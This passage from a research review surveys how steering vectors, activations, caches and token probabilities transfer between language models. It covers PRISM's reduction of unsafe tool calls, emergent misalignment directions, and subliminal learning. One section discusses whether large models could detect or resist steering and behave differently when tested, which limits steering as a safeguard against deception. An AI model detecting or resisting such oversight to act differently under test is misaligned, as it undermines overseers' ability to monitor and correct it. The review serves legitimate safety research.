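The savings are similar partly because, among the steering strengths that kept accuracy within a limit, Vitenko picked the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. But the direction also mattered, since random vectors from the small model, sent through the same maps, made the answers 4–7% longer.

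The vector also did better than the larger models' own vectors, which were the difference in means between activations before ordinary paragraphs and before "Wait". Those saved 26.7% of tokens in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. But the vectors being compared were computed by different methods as well as taken from different models. When Vitenko computed the difference in means in the 1.7B model and translated it to the 8B model, it saved only 22.0% of tokens, less than the 8B model's own vector computed the same way.

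The edited descriptions gave a better vector in the 1.7B model too, saving 42.9% of tokens on a set of easy questions, compared with 26.8% for the difference in means. So the small model's advantage was that Vitenko had already trained a natural language autoencoder for it, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Chen and colleagues similarly cut the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder for a larger model by 30–50% by starting from a translated version of a small model's autoencoder.

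Vitenko's vector changes the model's habit of checking its work, which can lower accuracy. On the competition problems, accuracy fell at every model size, probably because some of the checks the vector removed were useful. On the 1.7B model, a prompt asking for concise solutions was competitive with the vector. On the easy questions, the prompt saved 37.0% of tokens and lost 0.55 points of accuracy, while the vector saved 42.9% and lost 0.78 points.

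### Unsafe tool calls

A large model may also misbehave too rarely to provide enough examples for a vector. *PRISM* raises this problem for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. A model can refuse a request in words and still issue the harmful command. *PRISM* computed a direction associated with unsafe calls in three smaller models, translated it into larger models of the same families, and subtracted it there.

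In Llama 3.1 70B, the 8B model's direction lowered the share of responses with an unsafe call from 48% to 13%, a drop of 35.2 points. The 70B model's own direction lowered it by 29.9 points, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two drops only just excluded zero. In Ministral 3 14B, the translated direction lowered the rate by 7.7 points, and the model's own direction lowered it by 2.8 points. Qwen3.5 27B made no relevant calls during tuning, so steering could not lower its rate.

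The Ministral comparison is less favourable to the translated direction than it appears, because the tuning chose a strength four times as high for it as for the 14B model's own direction. At that higher strength, the model's own direction lowered the rate by 10.5 points, more than the translated one did, but it also lowered accuracy on legitimate tool use by 3.4 points.

*PRISM* has the best controls among these studies. Three random directions changed the unsafe rate by at most 1.6 points in any of the larger models, which rules out a general disturbance of the model as the cause. But in Llama 70B, a direction for making any tool call, safe or unsafe, lowered the rate by 28.4 points, about four-fifths of the translated direction's effect. A direction computed from shuffled labels lowered it by 17.6 points. Much of what transferred may therefore have been a general reluctance to use tools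 on these requests, even though accuracy on legitimate tool tasks hardly changed.

The measured size of the effect also depends on which model judges the responses. For the same Llama 70B responses, the drop was 38.6 points with Anthropic's Claude as the judge and 12.4 points with xAI's Grok.

### A transfer that failed its controls

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) produced it in four models from different families, with 1 to 3 billion weights each. The paper measured it by counting how many of 115 answers to questions unrelated to programming contained code or insecure programming patterns.

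Subtracting each model's own misalignment direction lowered the count from 70 to 32 in Qwen, from 83 to 32 in Llama, from 49 to 28 in Gemma and from 55 to 17 in Ministral. Syed then translated the directions between families, and six of the twelve possible transfers lowered the count substantially. Gemma's direction lowered Qwen's count to 27, below the 32 reached with Qwen's own direction.

This is weak evidence that the families share a direction for misalignment, because in all six cases a control vector, either random or at right angles to the translated vector, had at least half the translated vector's effect. The models' own directions clearly passed this control test in three of the four families, where the controls changed the count by at most two answers.

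Random directions did nothing in one experiment and a great deal in the other, which is odd because both used the same models. Syed gave each control the same length as the vector it was compared with, so one likely reason is that the translated vectors, and therefore the controls, were longer in the second case, long enough for a push in almost any direction to disrupt the habit of inserting code. Whatever the reason, success in the receiving model wasn't evidence of a shared concept here. Without the random vectors, these six transfers would have seemed to support the detective-story argument.

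### What a small source can supply

The larger models in these experiments already had the behaviours that the vectors brought out. They could refuse or comply, answer in French or English, and check their work or continue without checking. So the experiments can't show that a vector adds something its target lacks, and a vector from a weaker model is unlikely to do so.

These experiments count against one step in the argument for stronger sources. If a vector's value came from its source's knowledge, vectors from small models should be clearly worse than the target's own, but they usually work nearly as well. The exceptions have more to do with the map between the models, the method used to make the vector or the steering strength than with what the source knew. A large model may need very little from outside to change a disposition it already has.

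Most of the convincing transfers are between models of the same family, which share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data. Some transfers between families have also worked, such as the emotion vectors that Xing and colleagues moved from Ministral to Qwen. But Syed's results and the drop in Huang and colleagues' results with unrelated texts are reasons to ask for stricter controls on transfers between families.

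Even within a family, a linear map from a smaller model can't produce every vector in a larger one. Gemma-2 2B uses 2,304 numbers per token and the 9B model uses 3,584, so the translated vectors all lie within a 2,304-dimensional part of the larger space. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues found that features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features related to meaning transferred either well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific concepts.

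Vitenko tested something close to this by using the 1.7B model's autoencoder to describe the activations of larger models. At about 960 paragraph breaks, the small and larger models had processed the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the autoencoder could detect what was particular to the larger model, its descriptions of the two models' activations should have differed in the same way. These differences were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B model, so the descriptions mostly reflected the shared text.

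This is a serious problem for the detective-story proposal as a safeguard. A small model may have no representation of the deception that a researcher fears in a large one. It can supply a trustworthy direction for detective stories, but not for a plan it could not have formed. A map fitted on ordinary text is also likely to miss whatever is found only in the larger model.

### Models that notice or resist steering

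A translated vector would also be a poor safeguard if the large model could detect the steering, because it might then behave as it would in a test.

Steering could in principle be detected, because Mishra and colleagues' algorithm for recovering prompts fails on steered activations. This does not show that the steered model itself can use that failure to detect the steering. Some large models can occasionally detect, and even name, a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but they miss it more often than not. Translating a vector from a smaller model does not hide it, because the translated vector still changes the larger model's activations in an unusual way.

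A model can resist steering without noticing it. Possible examples are the restarts in Llama 3.3 70B and the failure to make larger Gemma models call a caracara an owl. Vitenko's results show little resistance of this kind. In a test that steered the 1.7B model at every paragraph break, the vector removed 99–100% of the expected expressions of doubt and worked as well at the fiftieth paragraph as at the first. The translated vector removed 88–92% of them in the larger models, although the 235B model needed twice the steering strength used for the 8B and 30B models. Steering a model to express less doubt may provoke less resistance than steering it to state a falsehood.

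However, the count of doubts can be misleading because it relies on a list of English words and phrases. In one example, the steered 1.7B model kept checking its work without using any of them. On the competition problems, it switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, and the count would miss any doubts it expressed in Chinese.

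## Passing a stronger model's states for each question, and training on its outputs

A fixed vector can't supply one enzyme for Gaucher disease and another for Fabry disease. A stronger model can, if it reads each question and passes on what it computes. The weaker model's output is then

$$f(q) = G\big(F(h_T(q),\, h_S(q))\big),$$

where $h_T(q)$ and $h_S(q)$ are the target's and the source's states for question $q$, $F$ combines them, and $G$ is the rest of the target. If the source has learned which enzyme is missing, $h_S(q)$ may contain the answer, so the fixed-vector argument no longer applies. But anyone who can run the stronger model on the question could also just use its answer. These methods therefore have to beat the weaker model alone, the same two models exchanging text, and ideally the stronger model alone.

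### Passing one activation

In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) passed a single activation from one model to another. Model A processes its prompt up to layer 26. Its activation at the last token then replaces model B's activation at the same layer and at the last token of B's prompt, and B writes the answer. Replacement worked better than adding or averaging the two activations. It also takes less compute than sending a written message, because A needs only part of one pass through its layers instead of a full pass for every token.

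In the first tests, A and B were copies of the same model. A was given a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and B had to name the country Alice was in. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly 2% of the time without communication, 77% with a written message, 83% with the activation, and 86% when one copy had both prompts. So a single activation can carry a fact that the receiver could not have got from its own prompt or training. The activation worked far better than Jumle's stored vectors did with the name of a dog, but the task was easier. Every prompt asked for a country, and Ramesh and Li had chosen layer 26 by trying hundreds of pairs of layers on this task and one other.

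They then gave both models the same questions, so A could contribute only what it had stored in its weights or worked out. In most of these experiments, the weaker Llama 3.2 3B passed its activation to the stronger 8B model. On 100 questions in college biology, the 3B model scored 11%, the 8B model 50%, and the combination 78%. The 3B model's score is far below chance, so some of its answers must have been in the wrong form. The combination begins three of the paper's five sample answers to such exam questions with "Step 1", which neither model does alone. The activation may have worked much like a prompt to reason step by step.

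Ramesh and Li report only two results for passing activations from the stronger model to the weaker one. With the 8B model's activations, the 3B model rose from 79.4 to 81.5 on writing factual biographies and from 58% to 61% on GSM8K. The 8B model alone scored 83.9 and 60%. They describe both results as better than either model alone, but the biography score is lower than the 8B model's, and the differences on GSM8K are only one to three questions out of 100. Exchanging written drafts worked much better on mathematics, with the two models reaching 75% on GSM8K and 80.2 on biographies.

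### Passing the whole cache

A hidden state leaves out the keys that let a model attend back to earlier tokens, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, pass on the source's entire cache of keys and values instead. Both models read the question. For each layer $n$ of the receiver, a trained network $F_n$, the fuser, computes an addition to the receiver's cache $C_n$:

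$$C_n^{\text{fused}}(q) = C_n(q) + F_n\big(C_n(q),\, C^{S}_{m(n)}(q)\big).$$

Here $C^{S}_{m(n)}$ is the source's cache at the matching layer, with layers paired from the last backward. A gate at each layer can switch the addition off. Training changes only the fuser, which learns from 500,000 examples to make the receiver produce the responses they contain.

This channel is far larger than a steering vector. The cache of Qwen3-0.6B holds 57,344 numbers per token, so for a 170-token question the fuser can change almost ten million numbers, and differently for each question. The fuser is also large, with 478 million weights in one pairing, nearly as many as the receiver.

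Several successors try to make this cheaper, since every pair of models needs its own fuser. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) sends the caches through a bottleneck of 64 to 512 numbers. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, uses no training at all and takes a weighted average of the two caches:

$$C^{\text{fused}} = \theta\, C^{S} + (1-\theta)\, C.$$

This requires caches of the same shape, which Qwen3's 4B and 8B models have, as do its 0.6B and 1.7B models. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over four multiple-choice tests. Fu and colleagues used a Chinese exam where Khare used a harder version of MMLU, but the other three tests are the same.

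| Source and receiver | Method | Receiver alone | With text | With cache | Source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B to 0.6B | Trained fuser | 37.0 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 76.6 |
| 4B to 0.6B | More complex trained fuser | 37.0 | 44.6 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| 1.7B to 0.6B | Weighted average | 42.1 | 44.5 | 46.1 | 56.5 |
| 8B to 4B | Weighted average | 69.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 | 73.6 |
| 4B to 8B | Weighted average | 73.6 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

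When the source was stronger, passing the cache beat exchanging text every time. But the text condition was at a disadvantage because Fu and colleagues told the source to describe the essential background knowledge in one sentence without giving the answer, while nothing kept the answer out of the cache. Their prompt for the test questions ends with "The correct answer is", so the source's state at the last token probably already encodes an answer letter.

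Of the receivers paired with a stronger source, only the 4B model beat its source. It did so by one point, and Khare had used the test results to pick the best of nine values of $\theta$ for each test. The combination also saved almost no time, taking 2.56 seconds per answer on one test where the 8B model alone took 2.57. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the 4B source alone was more accurate than either fused version and about as fast.

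### How much comes from the source

As a control, Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the source. The receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 9.5 points on average, compared with 11.0 when the source was Qwen2.5-0.5B, so most of that gain required no other model. The choice of source also made little difference on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, where the receiver scored 42.9%, 44.4% and 44.0% with sources of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion weights. The largest of these sources was a base model that often ignores instructions.

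Some of the gain may also come from the format of the answers. Fu and colleagues let the receiver write its answer and extracted a letter from the text, while Khare compared the model's scores for the possible letters. The same 0.6B model, unaided, did much better under Khare's scoring.

| Test | Written answer, alone | Written answer, with 0.5B source | Letter scores, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 39.2 | 52.6 | 53.6 |
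| ARC-Challenge | 41.0 | 54.5 | 52.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | 35.5 | 42.9 | 43.3 |

Reading the letter scores thus helped the receiver about as much as adding a second model did. The prompts may have differed slightly, but the tests seem comparable because the 4B model's scores on them differ by no more than two points between the two papers.

Neither explanation can account for the results of the more complex fuser, which brought the 0.6B receiver to 81.0% on ARC-Challenge and 62.8% on MMLU-Redux. On MMLU-Redux, the receiver correctly answered 72% of the questions that the 4B source got right. This is the clearest case so far of a weaker model giving answers it could not have found alone, although it may only have repeated choices the source had already made, without understanding them.

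### Swapping one question's cache for another's

If the receiver uses what the sender worked out about a question, a cache from a different question should lower its score. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests this on three published systems. In the first, LatentMAS, the sender and receiver are copies of the same model. The sender read four invented facts, for example that "invyqqz" keeps the signal word "zevrlel", and the receiver saw only a question about them with four options. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly with the right cache, about 24% with a cache of irrelevant facts, and 11% with a cache from another question, whose facts often misled it.

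The results were very different when the receiver could solve the problem itself. On GSM8K it scored 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On MedQA, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping it for the wrong one lowered it by only 0.4. A model can evidently benefit from a well-formed cache without using its information about the question. But both copies had the same weights, so the sender had no extra medical knowledge to pass on.

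The test of Cache-to-Cache used two different models, Qwen2.5-7B as the source and Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The receiver found the invented facts 23% of the time with either the right cache or the wrong one, so Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts. When the facts were in its prompt, the receiver was almost always correct. They add that this result doesn't make the method's benchmark gains an artefact. The method's fuser had learned from texts that both models read, so it wasn't trained to pass on facts that only the source had read.

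Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, trained for both situations. They first used two copies of Qwen3-4B to test how much of the cache the receiver needs. When the receiver could read the question, keeping 10 of the 288 groups of keys and values gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, and keeping all of them gave 91.7%. When it couldn't read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. A gain on questions that both models can read may therefore require very little from the sender.

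They then trained adapters between different sizes of Qwen3. When the receiver wasn't given the question, their method beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tests. An adapter between different models can therefore carry the content of a question. Whether it also carries knowledge from the source's weights depends on the training. In the first stage, the adapter learns to reproduce the cache that the receiver would have computed from the same text, so it is trained to leave out knowledge the receiver lacks. Only the second stage, which trains on correct answers, encourages it to include that knowledge.

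Caches can also be passed from small models to large ones, so the large model doesn't have to process the prompt itself. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) does this with linear maps. The larger models kept 73–98% of their normal accuracy, so the smaller models' caches were at best nearly as good as their own.

### One reading for many steps

*CKT-WAM* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) passes a 14B teacher's states to a 2B student for robot control. Both are world action models, which predict future video and the robot's next movements by refining random noise over many steps. Running the teacher at every step would be slow, so it processes the camera images and the instruction only once, and only up to layer 20 of 40. A small trained module compresses the teacher's states into a few extra tokens and appends them to the student's instruction. The student uses these same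 tokens at every refinement step.

On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with altered lighting, camera positions and other conditions, the student succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 82.2% without the teacher. Some of the gain could come from training the module, which makes up 1.17% of the weights, rather than from the teacher's knowledge. Feeding the module the student's own states, as Fu and colleagues did with caches, would separate the two effects.

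### Guidance through token probabilities

Models can also combine their outputs. If they share a vocabulary, researchers can add and subtract their next-token scores without an alignment map. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, took a base model with 1.7 billion weights and a copy that they had trained by reinforcement learning. They added the difference between the two to a larger student's scores:

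$$p(\cdot \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_0(s) + \lambda\,[z_{+}(s) - z_{-}(s)]\big).$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $z_0$ is the student's scores, $z_{+}$ and $z_{-}$ are the scores of the trained and untrained small models, and $\lambda$ is the strength. Suppose the student gives "So" a score of 2 and "Wait" a score of 1. The untrained small model gives them 1.5 and 0.5, and the trained one gives them 1 and 2. Training therefore changed the small model's scores by −0.5 and +1.5. With $\lambda = 1$, adding these changes to the student's scores gives 1.5 and 2.5, so "Wait" becomes the more likely token.

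Like a steering vector, this is a difference between two states of a model, but the models recompute it at every token. One problem is that the difference can be large for a token that neither small model would produce. If one gives it a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the other $10^{-9}$, the ratio is a thousand. Yang and colleagues therefore allow an increase only for tokens that at least one of the small models gives a reasonable probability.

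On three sets of competition problems, guidance raised the 4B base model's average from 13.6% to 33.0% and the 14B base model's from 25.9% to 41.1%. As with vectors from weaker models, elicitation is the natural explanation, especially since the subtraction removes what the two small models share and leaves mainly what reinforcement learning changed. Guidance also cut throughput from 5,600 tokens per second to 2,400, because three models have to run at every token.

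### Training on a teacher's text and states

Training the student avoids this extra computation for each question. Yang and colleagues had the guided 4B model write solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the unguided model on them. They did the same with solutions from stronger models. The table shows accuracy after four passes through the data.

| Who wrote the solutions | Writer's own accuracy | Correct solutions | Accuracy of the trained 4B model |
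|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base model, unguided | 13.6% | 209 | 20.8% |
| 4B base model, guided | 33.0% | 2,623 | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% | 2,961 | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9% | 3,136 | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.3% | 3,467 | 33.1% |

The best training data came from the 4B model itself, guided by an even smaller one. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student's own predictions shaping every token, which makes the solutions suit it better. Their tests cover mathematics, where the base model probably had much of the skill already. The student's own text would be a poor source of facts that were missing from its training data, but a stronger model's text could state them. This is the main advantage of ordinary distillation over vectors, although distillation did not always beat steering in the ExpertSteer experiments.

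A teacher's hidden states offer a richer training signal than its text. The student can learn to match them through a linear map $W$, with a loss such as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\lVert W h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{teacher}} \rVert^2.$$

Activations in the middle layers often contain facts about a person or place that the final output leaves out, so the second term can teach the student something that a single answer would not. Jiang and colleagues object that matching states layer by layer takes a lot of computation and ties the student too closely to the teacher's architecture, so they pass on a few compressed tokens instead.

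### Subliminal learning

In one odd case, called subliminal learning, training on a teacher's text seems to transfer little more than a steering vector. Researchers give a model the instruction "You love cats", have it write sequences of numbers, and remove any that refer to cats. A copy of the model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers names cats as its favourite animal more often.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compare two average shifts in activations. One is the shift that the instruction causes in the teacher, and the other is the shift that training causes in the student:

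$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big], \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{trained}}(x) - h(x)\big].$$

The two vectors became increasingly aligned during training, while students trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no alignment. Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the student's preference. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to an untrained model produced much of the preference, and undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of it. Of 16 animals, most of those that steering could make a model prefer were also ones that students learned to prefer from numbers. Students even learned random vectors, but their preferences did not visibly change.

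The effect appears to need a shared starting model. Some of a steering vector's effects depend on its meaning, and others are specific to one model's weights. Filtering the numbers removes the first kind, and another model can't use the second. Blank and colleagues tested this by steering a model towards a trait and checking whether it became better at predicting numbers from a teacher with that trait. It did when the teacher was the same model. OLMo 3 became worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, but two OLMo models with a common base became better at predicting each other's. The test measured prediction, not training across models, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

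Blank and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA and with optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight. Training all the weights produced no clear preference, and the vector did not explain the whole effect in Qwen. The disposition transferred from teacher to student in these experiments was one the model could already express. For a specialist model from another family to pass on its knowledge, the text itself would have to contain that knowledge.

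### Cost and access

These channels differ in what someone needs from the stronger model, as well as in what they can carry.

| Channel | What it can carry | Cost of each answer | Access to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Mostly a disposition or habit | Almost nothing extra | Activations, once, on chosen texts |
| States for each question | Content specific to the question, possibly including the answer | Both models process the question | Activations or cache for every question |
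| Token probabilities | A preference at each step of the answer | All the models run at every token | Scores for the whole vocabulary, usually a shared one |
| Text | Anything the stronger model can put into words | One model writes a message and the other reads it | Ordinary use |
| Training | Facts, skills and habits, within the student's capacity | Nothing extra once training is over | Text, or probabilities and states for richer methods |

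Anyone who runs a model's weights can now extract its activations with little difficulty. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that copies them while a model serves users. It slowed offline work by 0.4–6.8% and a moderately busy online service by about 6%.

Closed models' public interfaces return only text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders therefore can't use activation passing with these models, as Ramesh and Li acknowledge, and they can't compute steering vectors from them either. A developer could publish a vector without releasing the weights, but users would still need an alignment map, and fitting one normally requires the source model's activations. Outsiders can instead take vectors from open models or use the text that closed models produce.
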